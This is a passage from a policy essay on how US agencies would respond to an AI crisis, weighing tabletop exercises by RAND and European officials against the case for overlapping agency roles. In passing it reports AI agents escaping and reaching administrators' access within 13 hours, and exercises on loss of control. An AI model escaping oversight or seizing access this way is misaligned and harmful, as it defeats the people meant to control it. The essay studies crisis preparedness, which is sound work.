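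But the exercise's design made that finding almost inevitable, because it opens with the Principals Committee already meeting and the national security adviser in the chair. By then someone has taken the developer's call, understood it, told the other agencies and persuaded the White House to convene the cabinet. An unclear lead would do the most harm during those steps, and because the exercise skips them, it can't show how long they would take.

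The choice of players also limits the results. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND or other organizations, including 11 of the 12 in one run. RAND lists Defense, State, Treasury and Commerce among the departments that participants came from, but not Homeland Security, Justice or Energy. People from those three might have argued more about who was in charge.

More recent exercises in Europe came closer to measuring delay. For *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran one session with senior officials in each of three countries: Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members whose government had backed a fictional AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. Later, a rival model appeared that had similar abilities and few safeguards and that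 anyone could download, so the government could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company.

Participants lost time debating what they were facing because nobody had agreed beforehand when an AI incident became a national crisis. Naming a lead wouldn't settle that dispute over whether to act, but a written trigger might. Participants also depended on what the developer chose to tell them about its model, and found international negotiations too slow for a crisis. Like the American sessions, these started with the cabinet already assembled, so they have the same limitation.

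A workshop that the Institute for Security and Technology held in Washington in April 2025 probably came closest to testing for such delay. Participants played separate agencies, including the CIA and the State Department, and had to piece together uncertain reports of a possible loss of control at an AI company. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one participant, Peter Huang, as saying afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. Huang also thought it seemed impossible to write one that covered every scenario. This workshop alone can't show how much time a plan would save, but a similar exercise could.

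An exercise would test whether unclear authority causes delay far more directly than Katrina or Mythos can, and RAND would be well placed to run it. Girven writes that RAND's team had completed 52 runs of nine AI crisis scenarios in about a year. A new version could begin with one phone call to one agency on a Friday evening. Only half the groups would have a named lead, and observers would record how long each group took to alert the right agencies and reach a first decision.

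### The case for overlap

Some people think several agencies should share the work, even if it looks untidy. The National Cyber Director's office, Commerce, Treasury and the Pentagon all now have a part in AI oversight, and administration officials say this is the right arrangement for a technology that touches so many industries, the Missouri news station KQ2 reported. They have an obvious interest in defending the arrangement, but there are good arguments for it.

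Overlapping agencies can catch each other's mistakes. If two agencies each miss one serious warning in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same warning only one time in a hundred. The real benefit would be smaller, because their mistakes wouldn't be independent. CAISI, CISA and the NSA all depend heavily on what developers tell them, so before July 16 all three would probably have missed OpenAI's escaped agents.

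Rivalry can also speed up a response. If Cairncross had been the only official responsible for the response to Mythos, Bessent might have had less standing to complain that it was too slow. Amazon's warning in June went to Bessent, whose office was not formally responsible, but he could reach the right people the same day. An energetic official in the wrong department may pass on a warning faster than the responsible office would if it were slow to read it.

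How much delay unclear authority causes depends a lot on who is trying to reach the government. Amazon's chief executive can get a Treasury Secretary on the phone. An outsider without connections, such as the night engineer at a small utility, needs a published phone number much more than a large company does.

Settling on a lead agency too early can also put the wrong one in charge. In Robot Insurgency, a group that suspected China in the first half might well have asked the Defense Department to lead. A week later it would have needed people who understood AI models and could work with China. Hugging Face first reported what looked like a criminal hack and later learned that it was a test that had gone wrong. The COVID-19 emergency became too large for its first lead agency within two months.

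Handover rules partly answer this objection, because a provisional lead can pass the job on when the facts change. But an agency that has spent two days treating an incident as a foreign attack may be slow to accept that it isn't one, and it may have excluded the people with a better explanation from its calls.

Finally, a lead agency without enough staff would still be slow. CISA, FEMA and CAISI are all short of staff, and making any of them the lead would give it more work in an emergency without giving it more people. When the executive order still allowed 90 days for testing, Frazier and Rozenshtein questioned whether CAISI could review every model in that time, since companies had recently released six in three months.

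Planning would take little money away from staffing, though. Publishing a phone number, naming a provisional lead and practicing a handover would cost very little, while rebuilding CISA or enlarging CAISI would take years and a good deal of money. Even if unclear roles would delay the response by only two hours on the first night, that could matter, because the agents in July took less than 13 hours to get from one foothold to administrators' access.
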